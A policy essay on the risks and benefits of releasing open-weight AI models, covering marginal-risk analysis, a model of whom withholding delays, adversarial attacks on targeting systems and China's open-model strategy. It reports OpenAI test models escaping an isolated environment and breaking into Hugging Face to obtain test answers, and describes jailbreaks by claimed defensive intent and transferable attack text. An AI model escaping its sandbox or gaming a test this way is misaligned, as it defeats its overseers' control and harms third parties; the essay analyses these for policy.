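The marginal risk of a release depends on what else an attacker could use. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed this idea for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask evaluators to identify a specific threat, establish what attackers could already do without the open model, consider existing defences, and only then estimate how much risk the model adds. If a model gives dangerous advice that is also in any university library, publishing the model adds little danger.

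OpenAI applied this reasoning in August 2025, before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers tried to make the most dangerous version of the model that a capable attacker could produce. They gave it web browsing and trained it to do as well as possible on biological tasks relevant to creating a threat. They also trained it for contests in which players break into test systems. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available from open models but wouldn't substantially advance them.

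*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a biology test covering laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, and that DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A near-expert score doesn't mean that someone using the model could make a pathogen, which also takes materials, equipment and practice. OpenAI was right to test a maliciously altered version of gpt-oss, but the best open models are now well ahead of it, so the results are no reassurance about a release in 2026.

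Judging each release by its marginal risk can miss how small increases add up. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success, and each new open model raises the current chance by a tenth. The first release raises it to 1.1%, which seems negligible, but after 25 releases the chance is almost 11%, even though every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Something like this happens in practice, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of The Last Ones, and Kimi K3, launched a month later, reached step 17. A later model that reaches step 20 will seem to add only three steps.

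Evaluators can guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the start of 2025, and by setting an absolute limit on the abilities they will release. But a developer that respects such a limit will give up the benefits of release and prevent little harm if a competitor publishes an equally capable model the following week. Evaluators also shouldn't treat a closed model with similar abilities as a full substitute for an open one if the closed model's developer monitors users and can cut them off.

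### Testing a release against particular attackers

A model that is worthless to a lone novice may be useful to an organised gang. Zhang therefore wants evaluators to describe the attacker before they begin testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. The description would cover six attributes of the attacker, namely technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. A test that leaves these unstated is hard to interpret, because a model that fails to help undergraduates with a biology task might still help a trained biologist who has a laboratory and two years to work.

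| Attacker | What an open model might add | What a useful test would include |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with one computer | Advice and simple attack code from a small model | Small models and users without training |
| Criminal group with rented chips | Many cheap attempts on weakly defended networks | Removed safeguards and repeated attempts |
| Well-funded state unit | Greater volume and private use, added to its own experts' work | Hostile fine-tuning, expert guidance and a large budget |

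Tse and colleagues list four things to assess before release: the attacker, where people will use the model, what it enables them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. They recommend stricter warning thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because a closed model's developer can reduce the risk by monitoring use and restricting access.

Z.AI, which helped to write this framework, reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before publishing its weights in August. GLM-5.3 later broke Irregular's record for open models and produced the Firefox attacks. The review may still have been careful, since a developer may judge that early warnings and the benefits of openness outweigh the danger. But the framework leaves that judgement to the company that wants to release the model.

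Some Chinese developers have tried to make their open models less useful to hackers. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 before release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from the training data was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but not perfect. The protection from removing this material may last longer than training a model to refuse, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing skills instead of unlocking ones it already has, though a well-funded attacker might still manage it.

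No evaluation can prove that a release is safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Four months later, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's hacking tasks. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results, but developers of open models will soon be unable to rule out the same weapons risk, and they can't withdraw a model after releasing it.

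### What a rival's own programme gains

A rival can build its own AI from published weights without paying for the original training. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to make ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces.

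According to their paper, ChatBIT could gather and process intelligence and provide information for operational decisions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. They said it outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but didn't say how they measured this or whether any unit used ChatBIT. They fine-tuned it on only about 100,000 military dialogues, and a Meta research executive questioned how much new ability such a small set could have added. ChatBIT is therefore good evidence that a military laboratory can adapt an open model, but not that this particular model strengthened China's armed forces.

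Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the Chinese armed forces unauthorised. Days after the report, it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. It extended this permission to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in 2025 to several other allies in Europe and Asia. Until then, the licence had kept allied agencies that obeyed it from using Llama for military purposes, but it had not stopped the Chinese researchers.

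A rival can also learn from a published model without running it. 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, used Llama's architecture for its own model but trained the weights itself. A laboratory that has the weights can also study the model's internal activity and distil it with no limit on requests. The laboratory doesn't get the training methods, which total research transparency would reveal.

Llama's release in 2023 saved Chinese developers a lot of work. By 2026 Chinese companies were publishing most of the best open models, and they would learn little from an American release weaker than Kimi K3. They would gain much more from the weights of a leading closed American model, perhaps enough to close the gap of several months by which they trail in hacking capability. A country with few chips and no frontier laboratory would gain more than Chinese developers from either release, but mostly by using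 the model, since it couldn't train a successor.

### Why a published targeting model is easier to deceive

An enemy can also study published military software to find out how to defeat it. For example, a model might score each object in a camera image by how likely it is to be a tank. The model's weights determine how much each part of the image raises or lowers that score. An enemy who has the weights can calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to a tank's appearance would lower the score most.

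As a simplified example, suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and a slight change to any one of them moves the score by 0.001, up or down. An adversary who knows the right direction for every pixel can lower the score by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If the adversary guesses the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out and the typical total effect is √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundred times smaller. Real models are more complicated, but in them too, many changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a wrong answer.

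Such deception can work outside a computer. In 2019 Simen Thys and colleagues at the Belgian university KU Leuven used a published detection model to design a coloured pattern and printed it on a board. The model often failed to detect a person holding the board. Distance, lighting and the angle of view make this harder on a battlefield. But an enemy with its own copy of the model can test as many disguises as it likes in private, whereas it would have to test them in combat against a secret system.

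The source code that controls the weapon may show how confident the detector must be before the weapon fires, which sensor the program relies on when two disagree, or what it does when it loses its radio link. An enemy could use these rules to work out which sensor to confuse, even without the weights.

General-purpose models have the same kind of flaw. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight chatbots to find text that bypassed the chatbots' safeguards, and the same text also worked on several closed models, though rarely on Anthropic's Claude. A company that uses an open model to sort security alerts should expect intruders to practise on an identical copy. But most uses of a general model involve nobody trying to deceive it, and the developer of a hosted version can correct a weakness for all its users at once.

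Whenever a targeting model is used for its purpose, an opponent controls part of its input. There may be seconds to decide, and a mistake can mean missing an incoming missile or killing a civilian. Armed forces may keep the same version in service for years because they have to test every change. Friendly researchers could also find flaws in a published model, but fixing them requires retraining and retesting, and no known method removes them all.

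Secrecy is only a partial defence. A disguise that fools one model often fools another with similar training, so an enemy can test disguises on a substitute. The risk is greater if an army builds its detector by fine-tuning a public model, because the enemy can download the same original. An enemy may also recover the weights from a drone that crashes behind its lines. Designers should therefore assume that a capable opponent will eventually learn how the system works, and combine several kinds of sensor so that one disguise doesn't defeat them all. Even so, publishing the model would show every opponent how it works before any fighting starts.

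## Whom does withholding a model delay?

A developer that keeps its weights secret delays only the people who have no other way to get a similar model. A state's hackers may hardly have to wait, because they can steal the weights, train their own model on the outputs of a hosted one, or download a foreign model. A hospital's security team, or the volunteers who maintain a free program, may have to wait much longer. Withholding the weights can therefore delay defenders more than the attackers the developer is worried about.

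### Patching software and patching people

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote after a dispute over the language model GPT-2. OpenAI had withheld its largest version for much of 2019 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics objected that in computer security, researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker and then publish. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

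Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison with software flaws was hasty. Publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. The same is true for defenders, but their gain also depends on how many people work on a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. These factors all favour publishing software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and users' computers install it automatically. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to change the locks.

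Much AI misuse exploits human habits that are even harder to change than locks. Criminals have faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, for example, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

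By 2026 the main worry about open models was hacking, which exploits software that people can patch. The comparison with publishing a software flaw therefore fits today's models better than it fitted GPT-2, but not completely. Publishing the weights of a model that finds flaws lets everyone look for thousands of them, rather than giving defenders one to fix. A patch also protects only those who have installed it, so GLM-5.3's ability to turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks is worrying.

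Shevlane and Dafoe say that publication helps people most if they are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Who is in that zone depends on what the developer publishes. A new scientific idea mainly helps strong laboratories that had nearly found it, code helps people with less skill, and weights help those who couldn't afford the training run.

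### How long each group waits

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turned two of these factors into equations: how soon each group would get the capability anyway, and how quickly defenders can put it to use. The calculation is about access to a finished AI model and sets aside its training data and training code. The developer chooses among four policies:

- Under controlled access, customers get hosted access or some other restricted arrangement.
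- With a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model early, and the developer publishes the weights on a fixed date.
- Safeguarded open weights are available to everyone at once, with default safeguards that skilled users can remove.
- Minimally restricted open weights are available at once with few safeguards.

Commey divides users into three groups. While the developer withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute, and so do the many scattered defenders. Opportunistic attackers mostly don't bother, but their numbers grow when access is cheap and easy.

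Nobody knows in advance when a group will find a substitute, so Commey treats the waiting time as random, with a constant rate λ for each group. In the baseline case, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year, so they wait an average of 1/0.95 years, or about 13 months. Defenders have a rate of 0.70 a year and wait about 17 months on average.

To compare the two groups over the long run, Commey adds up each group's time with access, giving later years less weight. The discount rate ρ is 0.35 a year, so a moment *t* years from now counts e^(−0.35*t*) as much as the present. A group that gets the model today and keeps it for ever has 1/0.35, or about 2.86, discounted years of access. A group that waits *T* years has e^(−ρ*T*)/ρ. If a group gains access at a constant rate λ, the average value of e^(−ρ*T*) is λ/(λ + ρ), so its average access is λ/[ρ(λ + ρ)] discounted years.

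If the model is withheld, adversaries get 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30), or 2.09 years of access, and defenders get 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05), or 1.90 years. Access rises with λ, so the group that finds substitutes faster always gets more. Immediate publication would give both groups the full 2.86 years.

A government may care more about what a group can do by a particular date. If the government publishes the weights now, the group will have the capability in a year. If it doesn't, the group still has a 1 − e^(−λ) chance of having found a substitute by then. If one unit is the capability the model gives a group that would otherwise lack it, release therefore adds an expected e^(−λ) units.

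| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Added by release, one year on |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 13 months | 0.39 |
| Distributed defenders | 17 months | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Practically for ever | Almost 1 |

Releasing a model helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. If the model is easy enough to run, these attackers can use it once it is released but would struggle to get it otherwise. Supporters of release who compare only spies and defenders overlook this group, which withholding delays longest.

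The order of the first two groups could easily change. The table assumes the model is equally useful to both. If it were about 30% more useful to adversaries, they would gain more than defenders. Commey also works through a case in which defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries, at 1.5 a year compared with 0.2. Releasing the model then adds 0.82 of a unit to adversaries and 0.22 to defenders. This case could describe a poorly funded terrorist group that threatens large companies with plenty of suppliers.

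### When is release better than control?

Commey also compares what each group does with the model, because more access isn't the same as more harm. In a simplified version, open release becomes better than control once adversaries find substitutes fast enough. The threshold depends on how much worse off, if at all, release would leave society overall if adversaries could never find a substitute. Let θ be that loss as a share of all the harm adversaries could do with permanent access. Release is the better choice when the rate at which adversaries find substitutes exceeds ρθ/(1 − θ).

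If θ is 0.6, the tipping point is 0.35 × 0.6/0.4, or about 0.53 a year, an average wait of 23 months. If θ is 0.8, it is 1.4 a year, an average wait of less than nine months. If θ is 1 or more, because opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are severe, there is no tipping point, and control is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes. There is also no tipping point if other benefits are so large that release leaves society better off even at the start, in which case release is always better.

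In the extreme case, a rival state already has an equivalent model, which is plausible for China. Withholding then does nothing to limit that state, so the decision depends on the other effects of release. In Commey's baseline figures, which are invented, safeguarded release brings 0.26 units a year more than control does in general benefits, such as privacy and local control. It also adds about 0.21 units a year of opportunistic misuse and an irreversible loss equivalent to 0.13 a year. Release is therefore worthwhile if giving defenders the model prevents more than about 0.08 units of harm a year. The calculation shows that a rival already having an equivalent model is not enough by itself to justify publishing.

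### Giving defenders a head start

Giving selected defenders early access to a model works only if they have their protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights.

Suppose defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and adversaries at a rate of λ. The defenders finish first with probability μ/(μ + λ), and the chance that either side finishes within a window of τ years is 1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ). Multiplying the two gives the chance of a successful head start. The first and last rows below use Commey's figures, and the middle rows apply the same formula to shorter windows.

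| Defenders' average deployment time | Adversaries' average wait | Window | Chance that defenders are ready first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 13 months (λ = 0.95) | 1 year | 70% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 3 months | 42% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 2 weeks | 9% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 3 months (λ = 4) | 1 year | 11% |

In the last case, even an endless window would succeed only one time in nine. Announcing a long window does not help if defenders are slow and adversaries are fast. Commey therefore recommends tying the release date to results, such as tested patches and the number of systems protected.

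In August 2026 Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Those partners would have needed to deploy their protection in about 20 days on average to have an even chance of being ready in time. A company that can update its own website might manage that, but a hospital with old equipment probably couldn't. Project Glasswing gave its members a longer head start with Mythos Preview, through hosted access and with no date set for publishing the weights.

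Including allied governments among the selected defenders would extend protection to the national systems that American companies never see. But Commey's formula describes one representative deployment, and having one ally ready is much easier than having all of them ready. If nine allies each work independently at the baseline pace, the chance that all nine finish within a one-year window and before the adversaries is only about 23%. A government should therefore choose allies that can deploy quickly, or send engineers to help slower ones, instead of just adding more allies.

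Commey leaves out leaks by recipients. A rough way to include them is to add the risk of a leak to the rate at which adversaries find a substitute. With nine recipients and the invented 2% yearly risk used earlier for allies, the chance of a successful one-year head start falls from 70% to about 67%. With 32 recipients, it falls to 60%. The drop is modest because adversaries in the baseline are already likely to find a substitute fairly soon.

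The greater danger is that the weights leak to the public, including opportunistic attackers who would otherwise have had to wait for the release. Commey also assumes that the developer commits to a release date, but a real developer might learn during the window that the model is too dangerous to publish. After a leak, it would be too late to withhold the model. Giving allies hosted access would keep that option open.

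### Which policy came out best?

Commey compares all four policies by assuming that harm depends on the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do, and that a large gap is disproportionately harmful. Commey then adds opportunistic misuse and a one-time loss from weights that nobody can recall, and weighs the total against the general benefits of access.

With the baseline figures, a window of 1.72 years does best, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights. Controlled access comes third, and minimally restricted weights come last. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

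Commey then varied 13 of the figures together and found the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

These percentages show how often each policy won within the ranges Commey chose. The 43.6% for safeguarded open weights is not the chance that it is the right policy, because nobody knows which combinations resemble the real world. When Commey narrowed the ranges, controlled access won 7.7% of the time. With wider ranges it won 32.3%, almost as often as safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

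How the results change with particular figures is more informative. The next table divides each figure's original range into quarters and gives the share of combinations in each quarter for which controlled access was best.

| Figure that varies | Controlled access best, lowest quarter | Controlled access best, highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| How fast adversaries find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |
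| Amount of opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Extra benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-time losses from controlled systems | 25.8% | 12.7% |

The case for control depends much more on the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of access than on how fast adversaries move. Critics of control are right that faster adversaries weaken the case, but arguments about release that consider only what China already has leave out these larger factors.

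### How far to trust the result

Commey calls the figures illustrative, and some of the most important ones favour openness from the start. In every combination, the general benefits of open weights exceed those of controlled access, though by varying amounts. Commey also assumes throughout that open weights reach more than five times as much of the defensive community as controlled access does. That may be true, but it is a large part of the disagreement between supporters and opponents. Someone who thinks most defenders would rather use a well-run hosted service could reasonably reject the assumption.

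The success of safeguarded release also depends on safeguards that many attackers can avoid. In the simulation's baseline, default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders' work 13% less effective. Commey accepts that experts will remove the safeguards but expects casual users not to. However, casual users can download models whose safeguards someone else has already removed. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop refusing requests. Even in the simulation's widest ranges, safeguards deter at least 10% of opportunistic misuse. If they deterred almost none, safeguarded weights would differ little from minimally restricted weights, which did worst.

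Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute independently of the others. But the most likely substitute is often a foreign open model, which everyone gets on the same day. Suppose such releases contribute 0.60 to each group's yearly rate of getting a substitute, and private routes like theft contribute another 0.35 for adversaries and 0.10 for defenders. Each group's average access is unchanged, but the chance that adversaries get a substitute before defenders falls from 58% to 33%, and most of the time both get one together. Because Commey treats large gaps between the groups as especially harmful, assuming independence makes withholding look somewhat worse than it would be if open releases were frequent.

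Counting other developers' releases as substitutes also has the same weakness as judging each release by its marginal risk, because small contributions add up. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave out releases that other developers haven't made yet, and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is good advice for developers who can agree on a common rule. But an American company gains nothing by ignoring a model that is already published, such as Kimi K3. A fair review would count the substitutes that are available now and be much more sceptical about those that developers only expect.

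The calculation also assumes that a group either has an adequate substitute or doesn't. In practice, a substitute may be good enough to find flaws but not to carry out a whole attack. AISI's lags differ between short tasks and simulated networks, which suggests that a substitute will often be adequate for one purpose months before another. Defenders who have a substitute may also be unable to use it, since few own enough chips to run Kimi K3.

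Commey partly addresses this by adding delays between publication and effective use. With the other baseline figures unchanged, immediate safeguarded release does better than the window only if defenders start using the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries do. It seems doubtful that they would in hacking, because an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to test and install repairs across an organisation.

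A more serious weakness is that Commey assumes a figure for the expected loss from irreversible release and doesn't estimate it. In the baseline, this loss is 0.38 units for releasing safeguarded weights, a policy that beats controlled access by about 0.35 units. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, that advantage would disappear if release made one 0.35 percentage points more likely than the baseline assumes. Nobody can measure a probability that small. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, the result therefore depends almost entirely on a figure that has to come from outside the calculation. It depends less on that figure for a model that mainly finds flaws in websites.

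### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026 Hugging Face was responding to a break-in to its servers by an AI agent system. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped from an isolated test environment, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model, so withholding that model from the public did not prevent it from doing harm.

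To work out what the intruders had done, Hugging Face staff first sent the records to leading closed models through their hosted services, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The records contained real attack commands, so the models' safeguards, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

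The staff then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, so no stolen passwords or attack data had to leave the company. They analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which they said would usually take days. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later reconstruction in which Hugging Face says open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, deciphered most of the code the intruders had encrypted.

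The case is good evidence that hosted access to a model may be useless to a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that holding the weights can solve the problem. Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 to analyse what had happened and that a separate AI-based monitoring system raised the alarm, so the case doesn't show that GLM-5.2 stopped the attack. It also doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was better at the work than a closed model without the refusals would have been, since Commey notes that nobody has reported a matched comparison.

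Hugging Face is also an unusual defender, because it works with open models every day and had the machines and staff to switch to one during an attack. It waited almost no time for a substitute, so its experience is weak evidence of how long withholding a model delays an ordinary company. Readers of its disclosure disagreed about what a small firm would need to do the same analysis. One doubted that it could be done without a very expensive server, while another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers would be enough.

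Attackers could use GLM-5.2 too. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on online forums were sharing ways around the model's limits. Sometimes they only had to tell it that they wanted to protect their company from attack. One useful investigation doesn't show whether defenders gained more from the model's release than these hackers did.

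People drew different lessons from the episode. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform easily, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, argued that all defenders need powerful, unrestricted models, especially open ones. In its own disclosure, the company was more cautious and said the case was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

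That caution is justified, because the Chinese group that misused Anthropic's coding tool in 2025 had claimed to be doing defensive work. A better remedy is to check who is asking. Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst quoted by Soni and Singh of Reuters, called for "controlled capability allocation" instead of the same refusals for everyone. OpenAI took a similar approach after the attack by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models' hacking capabilities.

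Commey suggests that operators of critical infrastructure prepare one of two fallbacks before an emergency. They can keep a tested model on their own machines, or they can arrange an emergency mode in which a hosted provider would lift refusals for named staff and record everything they do. The second option gives access to stronger models and still lets the provider detect misuse, but it wouldn't have helped a foreign customer of Fable during the June 2026 cutoff.

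## Why do states and companies release strong models openly?

Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 in an emergency because Z.AI had paid to train the model and let anyone download the weights for free. Chinese companies do this with most of their best models, and Meta has started doing it again in the United States. These companies give away the weights because a free model can help them sell something else or take customers from a rival that charges for its own.

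### What a company gains from a free model

Once a model's weights are public, any company with servers can sell access to it. These hosts undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of computing. According to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy proposal from the Manhattan Institute think tank, Chinese models win customers largely on price.

Suppose the developer of a closed model charges $10 for a job that costs it $2 in computing. Several hosts then start running an open model that does the job almost as well, and they charge about $2. The developer can now charge only $2 plus whatever the better quality is worth to its customers. If that is $3, its price falls to $5 and its margin falls from $8 to $3. The margin helps pay for training the next model, so cheap competition may also make it harder for the developer to stay ahead.

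A company that publishes its model's weights earns little when others host the model, so it needs another source of income. Nvidia also makes chips, and it sells more of them when more organisations run their own models. Alibaba earns money by renting out cloud computers. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it loses less than OpenAI or Anthropic does when the price of AI falls.

A free model can also set technical standards. Companies that build on it write their tools and tests around it, which makes switching difficult, and other programmers make their software compatible with it. Hugging Face lists 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen series, 2.6 times as many as from all of Meta's models. A commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that China seeks this kind of advantage when it presents open models as a global public good.

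Customers have reason to want a model's weights, because running the model themselves lets them avoid sending their data to its developer. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* points out that OpenAI could comply only because the conversations were on its servers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that buyers of closed models reveal business knowledge by using them, in addition to paying for them. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument, since it rents out computers on which customers can run their own models.

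A company that trails the leader loses less revenue by releasing its weights, because customers pay a premium mainly for the best model. Chinese companies have another reason, since foreign customers who would never send them data may still run their models on their own servers. Neil Chilson, a witness at a House of Representatives hearing, said the Chinese got ahead in open models partly because "they had no alternative", according to EIN Presswire's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Legislative Hearing on American Economic Competitiveness*.

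### China's open-weight strategy

Chinese developers turned to open weights after two shocks in late 2022, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. In October the United States restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China, and in November OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Developers who had expected to compete now had fewer chips and more catching up to do.

The Chinese government has come to support open release for its own reasons. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe this support as a response to constraints. Openness helps offset a shortage of computing power that, according to leading Chinese founders, leaves the country about two years behind the United States. It gives Chinese chipmakers a model to design for, since engineers can tune a processor to a model much more easily if they can run the weights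 themselves. It also takes advantage of the fact that the United States lacks legal tools to regulate published weights.

The strategy has worked by most measures of use. Hugging Face found that Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on its platform between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models had one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of the American ones.

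The change has been faster on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of its traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025. By April 2026, models from Chinese laboratories handled more than 45% of weekly traffic. Over the summer, Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, put the share of Chinese models, most of them open-weight, at close to 60%. These figures overstate China's share of the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

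President Xi Jinping endorsed openness at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. He called the moment a historic opportunity to encourage open source and promised to help developing countries build their AI skills. The day before, 29 countries had founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai.

But the second of the four principles Xi set out in the speech was to keep AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a version of the party's old formula of insisting on both development and security while admitting that they can conflict. He thinks Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance them. Cheung and Wang see officials converging on a tiered system in which ordinary models would be released freely, frontier models would be reviewed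 first, and the most sensitive ones would be confined to China.

### Does a free model bring political influence?

Rogin and Frankel describe a fear in Washington that China could gain lasting influence over the software that governments, armed forces, hospitals and banks use. But Moonshot can't disable a copy of Kimi K3 in somebody else's data centre the way Anthropic disabled Fable in June.

Developers in Japan and Singapore have built on Chinese models, though both countries compete with China. In March the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model, with some funding from the government's national AI programme. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Another developer with Japanese government funding built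 on Qwen, as did the makers of Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model. There is no public sign that using Chinese models has changed either country's policy towards Beijing.

A developer can still influence users through the behaviour it trains into the model. The American testing centre CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models, even when testers used downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models and asked in English. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that mentioning Tibet or the Uyghurs made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, reported in June 2026 that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government.

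These results are a good reason for an American agency to avoid such models, but they don't prove sabotage, because training a model to avoid certain subjects might accidentally harm its other work. In CAISI's test, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. The Manhattan Institute suggests from this that China may have deliberately made its models easy to jailbreak. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek spent less on safety training. The institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor, though users can't rule one out.

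Beijing has more leverage over future models than over those already released. A company that has built its products around Qwen will want Qwen's successor, and China could delay it or offer it to friendly governments first. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that if Europe relied uncritically on Chinese open weights, it would only exchange one dependency for another. The new dependency would be milder, because users would keep the models they already have. China would also damage its reputation for openness by using this leverage, much as the United States damaged its reputation as a supplier in June.

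### Is the supply of open weights closing?

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. In response, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a commentary that month titled *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* According to its subtitle, the countries with the most at stake are those that want "AI sovereignty", meaning AI they control themselves.

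The draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code or unpublished training methods of a leading model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would fall under this rule if it crossed any one of three thresholds:

- Its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this level, and the largest are at about a fifth of it.
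- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3, and other developers' next models may well join them.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, safety or how much people use it. The draft doesn't say whose ranking counts.

A separate list would ban some exports outright, including AI that can attack critical infrastructure and models trained on the most sensitive Chinese data. Weights that are already public would be exempt, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect.

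For open-source releases, the ministries propose "automatic" licences. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, thinks their priority is to monitor releases rather than obstruct them. A ministry spokesperson suggested that companies could report a release and go ahead at once, though China's automatic licences for imported goods have usually taken ten working days. Colville also thinks the ministries have created leverage they could use later to delay or block a release. The comment period ended on 15 November. Five days later, the law firm Akin said in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the scope of the rules was still unsettled, although companies already had to register their exports.

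The supply of strong open models may already be shrinking. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. This is weak evidence of a change in policy, because Alibaba had also kept earlier flagships closed and may simply want to charge for this one.

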